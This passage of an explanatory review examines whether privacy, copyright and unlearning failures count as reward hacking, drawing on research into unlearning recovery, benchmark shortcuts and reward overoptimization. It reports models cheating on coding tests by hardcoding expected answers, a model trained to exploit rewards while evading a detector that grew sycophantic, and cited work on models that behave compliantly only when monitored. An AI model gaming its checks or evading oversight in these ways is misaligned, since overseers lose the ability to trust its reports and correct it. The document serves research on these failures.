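Nobody can directly calculate whether a large model's weights still hold unlearned information, so Deeb and Roger tried to recover it. They used facts that give almost no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If the model could then recall the remaining facts, its weights must still have held them, as in the example with the gate.

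They tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One was gradient difference and another trained the model on wrong answers. The third, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when it reads about the forbidden topic. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%, and then measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

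For facts learned in the original training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Guessing accounts for part of that, because the questions were multiple-choice. For example, if the original model scored 60% and guessing gives 25%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scored about 53%. It would then have recovered 28 of the original's 35 points above chance, or 80%.

Deeb and Roger could often recover facts even when they left out the retain term, so that term alone probably doesn't explain why the methods fail to remove them. When they strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material had dropped to 25%, they could still recover the supposedly forgotten years.

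Deeb and Roger got a different result for invented birthdays that they had taught the model shortly before unlearning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about that level. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently taught facts are stored more superficially and are easier to remove, though they tried only one such dataset. Developers who test unlearning on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on facts the model learned earlier.

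Retraining also recovered information that a model certainly still contained. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half kept everything it had learned. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

A failure to recover facts is harder to interpret than a success. If the facts were still in the network but each was stored in a different part, retraining on some of them might not recover the rest. The experiments also don't show how unlearning would affect long passages, since a model can lose the exact wording of a page and still answer questions about it.

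### Methods that resist retraining

Newer unlearning methods are designed to withstand retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations, the directions in which they vary most, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Its method, MCU, also changes the minor components. The paper reports that, after retraining, models unlearned with MCU scored markedly lower on the cybersecurity part of WMDP than models unlearned with other methods, while remaining useful for other tasks. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) also finds unlearned models vulnerable to retraining and proposes another method to make them more robust.

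Resistance to one attack is some evidence of removal, but not proof. Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise, an earlier method designed to make retraining difficult. When they tried many more training settings than usual, retraining the RepNoise model reached the same accuracy as retraining the original model.

### Passing a benchmark without forgetting

*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examined how researchers usually decide whether unlearning has worked. Of 72 papers from 2024, 82% used separate sets of questions about the material to forget and the material to keep. TOFU, a popular benchmark of this type, uses questions about fictional authors.

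Thaker and colleagues got an almost perfect score on the TOFU unlearning benchmark with a simple word search. If the question or the answer contained the full name of an author the model was supposed to forget, the program replaced the answer with a refusal. It blocked between 99.7% and 100% of the answers about those authors and no others. The model's weights never changed, so everything it had memorized about them was still there.

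They then put two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about an author the model should remember. A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten material got the first wrong and the second right. A model trained to prefer refusals declined both. A third system, ECO, uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and then corrupts the model's input. It answered both questions correctly.

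In another test, they replaced one wrong option in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that often appears in WMDP's unlearning data. The original model generally did slightly better with this change, but after unlearning with RMU, overall accuracy fell by 28%. The method had evidently made the model react to a word associated with the topic, whatever the question was about.

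The most serious failure involved ECO's classifier on the WMDP benchmark. The testing software adds a sentence naming the subject to every question, and the names of the harmless subjects tended to include the word "college". The classifier was trained on the benchmark's own questions and used this cue to sort them perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the added sentence, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

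### An incomplete fix or an exploited test?

With an unlearning objective like gradient difference, gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and suppressing memorized text is often the quickest way to do that. Developers choose the loss, run a benchmark and stop when the score is good enough. Unless they train on the benchmark's questions or keep adjusting the settings to improve the score, they use the benchmark only to decide when to stop. In that case, the model hasn't been optimized for the benchmark, even if it passes for the wrong reason.

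An incomplete fix works on the prompts used in training but less well on others. A model that exploits the test responds to a feature of the test unrelated to the forbidden material. Both can produce the same benchmark score, so testers have to vary the topic and the test's wording separately to tell them apart. The refusal rates below are invented.

| Question | Incomplete fix | Exploited test |
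|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topic, benchmark wording | 95% | 95% |
| Forbidden topic, other wording | 60% | 5% |
| Harmless topic, with the wording that marks forbidden questions | 5% | 90% |

ECO's classifier comes closest to fitting the last column, because it relied on the subject line that the testing software added. The classifier learned this cue through gradient descent, but the developers had supplied the benchmark's questions as training data. Thaker and colleagues treat it as an example of how benchmarks encourage overfitting and do not accuse anyone of cheating. The classifier is separate from the language model, so this isn't a case of a language model learning to exploit an unlearning test.

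The RMU-trained model's reaction to "SARS-CoV-2" is better described as a crude fix, because the word is connected to the forbidden topic and the model would react to it outside the benchmark too.

To show that a language model had learned to exploit a test, researchers could again compare two copies, both trained to forget the same material but each scored with a differently worded test. If each copy suppressed the material only under its own test's wording, training had adapted it to that test. If both copies suppressed the material under both wordings but leaked it after retraining, they would have the ordinary problem Deeb and Roger found.

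The book experiments can reveal that the text was still in the model, but because further training changes the weights, they cannot show whether the earlier refusals depended on the wording of a test. So far, incomplete removal is enough to explain the results for GPT-4o and Llama.

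## Which of these resembles the specification gaming that alignment researchers worry about?

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define specification gaming, which they usually call "reward hacking" when the proxy is a reward. On the broadest definition, it happens whenever an optimizer exploits a flaw in a proxy, so both engineers and gradient descent can do it. A narrower definition counts only cases where training on a flawed signal shaped the policy. Researchers worry most about a model that represents its evaluator, for instance by recognising when it is being tested, and acts on that knowledge.

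Developer tuning and user bypasses count as specification gaming only under the broad view. Adversarial attribute removal and unlearning come closer to the narrower view, though incomplete removal explains most of the results. None of the privacy and copyright cases shows a model using information about its evaluator.

### Where researchers draw the line

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines optimization broadly, as any search that produces a series of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher proxy reward. Its examples include a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonuses, universities that rejected their best applicants to look more selective, and an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

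Their formal definition compares two policies, π and π′. If J₁ is a policy's average score on the proxy and J₂ its average score on the true goal, the proxy is hackable when some pair of policies satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ would improve the proxy score and make the real result worse.

A proxy can give the more harmful of two models the better score even if it never ranks two individual outputs wrongly. Suppose a copying test gives 1 point to new writing, 1 to a near-copy and 0 to an exact copy, and that these cause 0, 5 and 6 units of harm respectively. No text scores higher than a less harmful one. But a model that always writes near-copies averages 1 point and 5 units of harm, while one that produces new writing half the time and exact copies the other half averages half a point and 3 units of harm.

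Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies can randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or when the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same score. Almost every privacy or copyright test is therefore hackable in this sense, so we learn little about any particular system by showing that its test is hackable. If there are only finitely many policies to choose from, however, useful unhackable proxies exist. A leak score could therefore be safe for choosing among twenty finished models but unsafe as a training reward.

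Hackability is also a property of the proxy and the goal, so a proxy can be hackable even if nothing has optimized for it. The near-copies that passed MemFree show that exact matching is hackable, though nothing had searched for them.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It covers models trained against a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when the training raises the predicted score but lowers the true one. This excludes a user who tries 5,000 prompts on a frozen model.

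*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts with a proxy that correlates with the goal under some base policy. It counts a policy optimized for that proxy as reward hacking only if the policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. A proxy can rank some policies wrongly and still satisfy the less strict definition.

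The threshold excludes cases where a misleading privacy score can do harm even though the system has improved. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder leaked less about race after adversarial training, so on privacy alone it would not count as reward hacking. But its training score suggested that the leak was completely gone, and someone who believed the score might have published data they would otherwise have kept private.

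None of these definitions covers the strongest concern, active manipulation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton set aside in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Beigi and colleagues cite more recent work by MacDiarmid and others (2025), in which models that had learned to exploit a reward could go on to appear compliant when monitored while pursuing other objectives when unobserved.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) includes a small test of whether language models behave differently when watched. Çağatan and Zhao gave four models a text grid with a short route through a hazardous area and a supervisor who was sometimes absent. A model that behaved well only under observation would take the longer route when the supervisor was present. All four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. This is unsafe, but it shows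 no sensitivity to being watched, perhaps because the prompts did not explain the supervisor's role.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Feedback path | What gets updated | Discovered or designed? | Does it carry over? | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsearched near-copies | None | Nothing | Neither; the filter's rule allowed them from the start | To any memorized text that a verbatim filter guards | Measure near-copies, or keep the text out of training |
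| Developer tuning | The team reads test scores | Data, settings, choice of model | Either | A lucky score disappears on new records; a weakness in the test remains | New records and a stronger attack, run by someone else |
| User search | The user sees refusals and answers | The prompt | Discovered by trial, then often shared | To other users and sometimes other texts, until the safeguard changes | Limit repeated attempts and cover the bypasses people use |
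| Adversarial attribute removal | The adversary's loss reaches the encoder | The encoder's weights | Discovered by gradient descent, if there is a hidden code at all | Yes, the attribute stayed readable in new tweets | Train new attackers on the frozen encoder, then change the objective |
| Refusal training | The reward for declining | The model's weights | Designed, since developers asked for refusals | Partly; altered prompts and further training can undo it | Add an outside filter, and don't treat refusal as deletion |
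| Unlearning | The loss on the material to forget | The model's weights | Gradient descent finds suppression easier than removal | To ordinary questions, but often not through retraining | Retrain on some of the facts and test the others |

Under the narrower definition, specification gaming requires feedback that reaches the weights and a strategy that training discovered. Refusal training meets only the first condition, because a model that declines to recite a novel is doing what its developers rewarded. Unlearning is closer, because developers wanted the material removed and gradient descent suppressed it instead, though not necessarily by adapting to a particular test.

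Carry-over determines how much damage a strategy can do. A bypass that works for one user spreads only if people share it, whereas a strategy stored in the model's weights is available in every conversation, including ones nobody thought to test.

### Does the kind of optimizer matter?

Gao and colleagues compared selection with reinforcement learning to test whether two processes that optimize the same flawed proxy find the same flaws. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured the gold reward of the results.

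In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. The weights stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score updates the weights. To put both on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the model's behaviour from where it started, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y from the optimized policy

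Here π₀ is the original policy and π is the optimized one. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to answers that were rare under π₀.

For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the divergence. Rank the original model's answers by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection makes an answer at rank u n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

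KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 5.9 with n = 1,000 and 10.0 with n = 60,000, so a search 60 times larger moves the policy less than twice as far.

Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β differ for each method and each proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, the best-of-n curve peaking at d = α/2β and the other at d = e^(α/β − 1). Past the peak, more optimization makes the answers worse by the gold standard, even as the proxy score keeps rising.

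That decline helps to separate bad luck from exploitation. If the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise, and both follow a normal curve, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

variance of the goal / (variance of the goal + variance of the noise)

points of real improvement. This fraction can be zero but never negative. It is zero for the twenty equally leaky variants in the earlier example, where choosing the best score achieved nothing but did no harm either. Gao and colleagues saw real quality fall, so noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. They think that optimization mostly pushed the answers into regions where the proxy had never learned to judge.

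Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did to produce the same improvement or deterioration. But the methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence. They concluded that divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimizers, because a policy can change a lot without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can exploit a flaw.

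*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) later proved that the divergence formula gives an upper bound, which is not always the exact value. For example, if a model recites the same memorized passage every time, choosing among 1,000 recitations changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0, but the formula gives 5.9.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

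√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. Raising M from 600 to 300,000, as they did in their experiments, increases √(ln M) by only about 40%. The fit was almost equally good for best-of-n and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. However, the idealised form only reweighted 8,192 answers that the original model had already written for each prompt. Nobody trained a policy, so the experiment could not show what training might discover beyond those answers.

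Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, focuses on the difference between selecting from a model's answers and training the model. Selection can return only what the original model writes. If a model produces an exploit once in 10,000 answers, best-of-100 has about a 1% chance of encountering it. Training that rewards the exploit could make it the usual answer. Wahi also shows that an exploit may lie close to the model's normal behaviour, so distance from that behaviour does not determine the danger by itself.

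The kind of optimizer therefore affects which flaws it can find, and whether they persist, more than it affects which flaws exist. If one company uses a leak detector to pick the least leaky of 100 responses and another trains its model against the same detector, both face the same blind spots, but only the second builds them into its model's weights.

### Where training has produced gaming

Coding provides some of the clearest evidence, because testers can show a model some tests and hold others back. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a solution as reward hacking if it passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the rate of reward hacking was 42% to 55%, depending on the instructions placed before the task.

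Beigi and colleagues used three open models that could either solve a programming problem or cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of cheating from 3.8% to 56.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and by similar amounts for the other two. The exact rates depend on GPT-4, which was used to classify responses as cheating. Llama's share of problems solved on hidden tests also rose, from 31.6% to 37.1%, so a definition based only on average quality would miss the increase in cheating.

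A related experiment trained a model to exploit the coding reward while avoiding detection by a second network. The model also became more sycophantic, giving up correct answers when users disagreed, although it had not been rewarded for that. This suggests that gaming can carry over to different tasks. But the model was trained specifically to seek exploits, so gaming might carry over less after ordinary training.

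The training context also affects how far a learned behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models to show behaviours such as reward hacking and sycophancy, each under one of fifteen system prompts (instructions that precede the user's message). A behaviour spread more widely when the training prompt put the model into an internal state close to its default one. Distance from the default correlated with narrower spread, at 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. The models in this part of the work learned reward hacking from examples, so the results don't show how gaming starts.

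Preference models produce patterns that look less deliberate. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward kept rising, while scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

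Some patterns also spread into the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, even though the reward model did not score that reasoning. The share of reasoning passages that named the online forum used as the source of the writing prompts grew from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that patterns rewarded in answers may transfer to the reasoning because the answer depends on it. The passages named the source of the prompts, not the reward model, so this is weak evidence that the model represented its evaluator. Privacy tests that check only the final answer can still miss changes that training makes elsewhere in the output.

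A similarity score used as a reward comes closest to the filters discussed here. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for covering the points human critics had made. The model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. When the researchers changed the similarity measure and trained for longer, the model began repeating identical critiques. A copyright reward would favour low similarity instead of high, but it would have the same weakness if a model could change the measured wording without changing the content a reader gets.

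### Can a frozen model game a score?

A model can also respond to a score during a conversation, without any change to its weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model revise essays using ratings and comments from another. The ratings improved from draft to draft, while human readers judged that quality had stalled or fallen. The severity of the reward hacking depended on model size and on whether the writer and the evaluator shared the same context.

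*COBALT* (2026) reports a similar problem in coding. When given faulty test results, even recent models often revised their programs to match those results instead of the intended behaviour. Whether that is gaming is debatable, because a model that follows a wrong test may be using it as evidence of what the user wants.

Çağatan and Zhao's results raise the same doubt. In a simplified boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, without any training on the task. But the prompts did not state the goal. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its score on the hidden goal rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from the goal being missing from the prompt. It still did worse than a reasoning model that had received no such instruction, so the missing goal doesn't explain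 the whole failure.

They found firmer evidence when they trained smaller models on the visible reward, which widened the gap between visible and hidden reward. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which led the models to settle on a locally rewarding strategy before trying the safer one.

A model can adapt to a filter this way only if it receives the filter's verdict, and the adaptation normally ends with the conversation unless somebody saves it. Wahi describes a company's automated prompt revision that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, without making the system more precise at identifying defects. The saved prompt would have used that vocabulary on every later input, though a reviewer could read the prompt.

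### How far the analogy goes

The case for treating privacy and copyright filters as examples of the same problem is that a repaired proxy can still be exploited in new ways. Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model on about 15,000 pairs that targeted the exploits they had found, but the new model was also exploited, mostly in different ways. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) filtered out simple exploits and added a reward based on length, which introduced new ones. A company that extends its copying filter to ignore differences in spacing, and then in spelling, could also see new exploits.

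Independent tests can expose gaming in both settings, and the tester doesn't need to know whether a person or gradient descent found the weakness. The exploits in the dialogue experiment worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had played no part in training. Hidden tests reveal when a coding model satisfies only the visible tests, and Aerni and colleagues' stronger attack exposed weaknesses in privacy defences that had looked good under the usual attack.

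The first argument against the comparison is that people search for exploits differently from gradient descent. A user trying to extract a novel often knows the book, understands what a refusal means and can borrow a trick from a stranger. Gradient descent makes small changes without any such knowledge and keeps whatever raises the reward, so it may never reach an exploit that a person would find quickly. It may also find one that no person would think of, like the faint signal that CycleGAN encoded in its maps. Success by users or developers is therefore poor evidence of what training will produce.

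The incentives also differ. A coding model may cheat because solving the problem is hard and writing in the expected answer is easy. Leaving the secret out is often the easy way to satisfy a privacy filter, unless something else rewards keeping it, as with an anonymiser or a writing assistant that earns higher ratings for passages readers recognise and like. Evidence from coding should therefore worry developers of systems with that competing reward more than developers who reward a model only for saying less.

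The analogy helps us learn about proxies but is weak for predicting policies. A user's bypass shows that an exploit exists, but a better guide to what training might do with it is how often the model produces it unprompted, because training can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes. The near-copies that passed MemFree may therefore be better evidence about future training than thousands of elaborate jailbreaks.

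### Choosing a remedy

Remedies for learned gaming change the training process. A common one penalizes KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this improved real quality no more than stopping training early did. For Llama 3.1 8B, Beigi and colleagues found that such a penalty cut cheating from 56.9% to 43.7%. Retraining the reward model on known exploits cut it to 32.3%, and lowering the reward whenever a trained auditor flagged a suspected exploit cut it to 18.4%.

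Zhao and colleagues got better results in their own setting with a penalty that keeps the model's default behaviour close to a reference. Reward hacking fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains. The figures come from different tasks and definitions, so they don't show which method is best overall.

None of this would stop a user from trying another prompt or a team from reporting its luckiest result. A company that doesn't know which process it faces can start with an independent test, which helps in every case, and choose the more expensive remedy once it knows the feedback path.

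### When people and training act together

Many real systems combine these processes. Developers often train several models and release the one with the best leak score, so the score influences which weights are released even if it never enters a loss. Choosing one of twenty models conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about the test. That is enough to pick a model that happens to leak in ways the test misses, but far too little to build an elaborate evasion.

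Choosing repeatedly is more powerful than choosing once. If a team makes twenty variants of each round's winner for ten rounds, its choices can convey up to 43 bits, and each round builds on the last. Evolution works the same way, and an evolutionary search produced the circuit that picked up signals from its neighbours. Metric overfitting by engineers can therefore become much like learned gaming, even without a gradient computed from the score, and this is the strongest case for the broad view.

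A filter can also enter training through the data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common procedure in which a model writes samples, a reward model filters them, and the accepted samples become new training data. Suppose a company uses a verbatim filter in place of the reward model. As in the earlier Copilot example, the model completes a famous passage with 70 exact copies, 20 near-copies and 10 pieces of new writing. The filter rejects the exact copies and accepts the other 30 samples. If the model learns to match those 30, it will write near-copies about 67% of the time, up from 20%.

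The procedure has reduced recognisable copying of both kinds from 90% to 67%, but the model has now learned in its weights to produce near-copies. Another round with the same filter would change nothing, because everything the model writes now passes. Suppose instead that users rate the familiar text highly, and the company gives near-copies twice the weight of new writing in training. The share of near-copies then reaches 80% after one round and 89% after two. Training now favours text that passes the filter and still gives readers the passage, which meets the narrower definition of specification gaming even though people supplied the ratings.

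Companies also feed user bypasses back into training, usually to teach the model to refuse them. The bypasses users find then determine what the model learns, and users respond by looking for new ones. Wahi calls this co-adaptation, to distinguish it from optimization against a fixed test. If the model learns only the wording of the reported bypasses, it will do well on a test made from the same reports and fail on the next variation. Developers can check for this by keeping whole families of bypasses out of training, such as every prompt that relies on altered spelling, and testing the retrained model on those.
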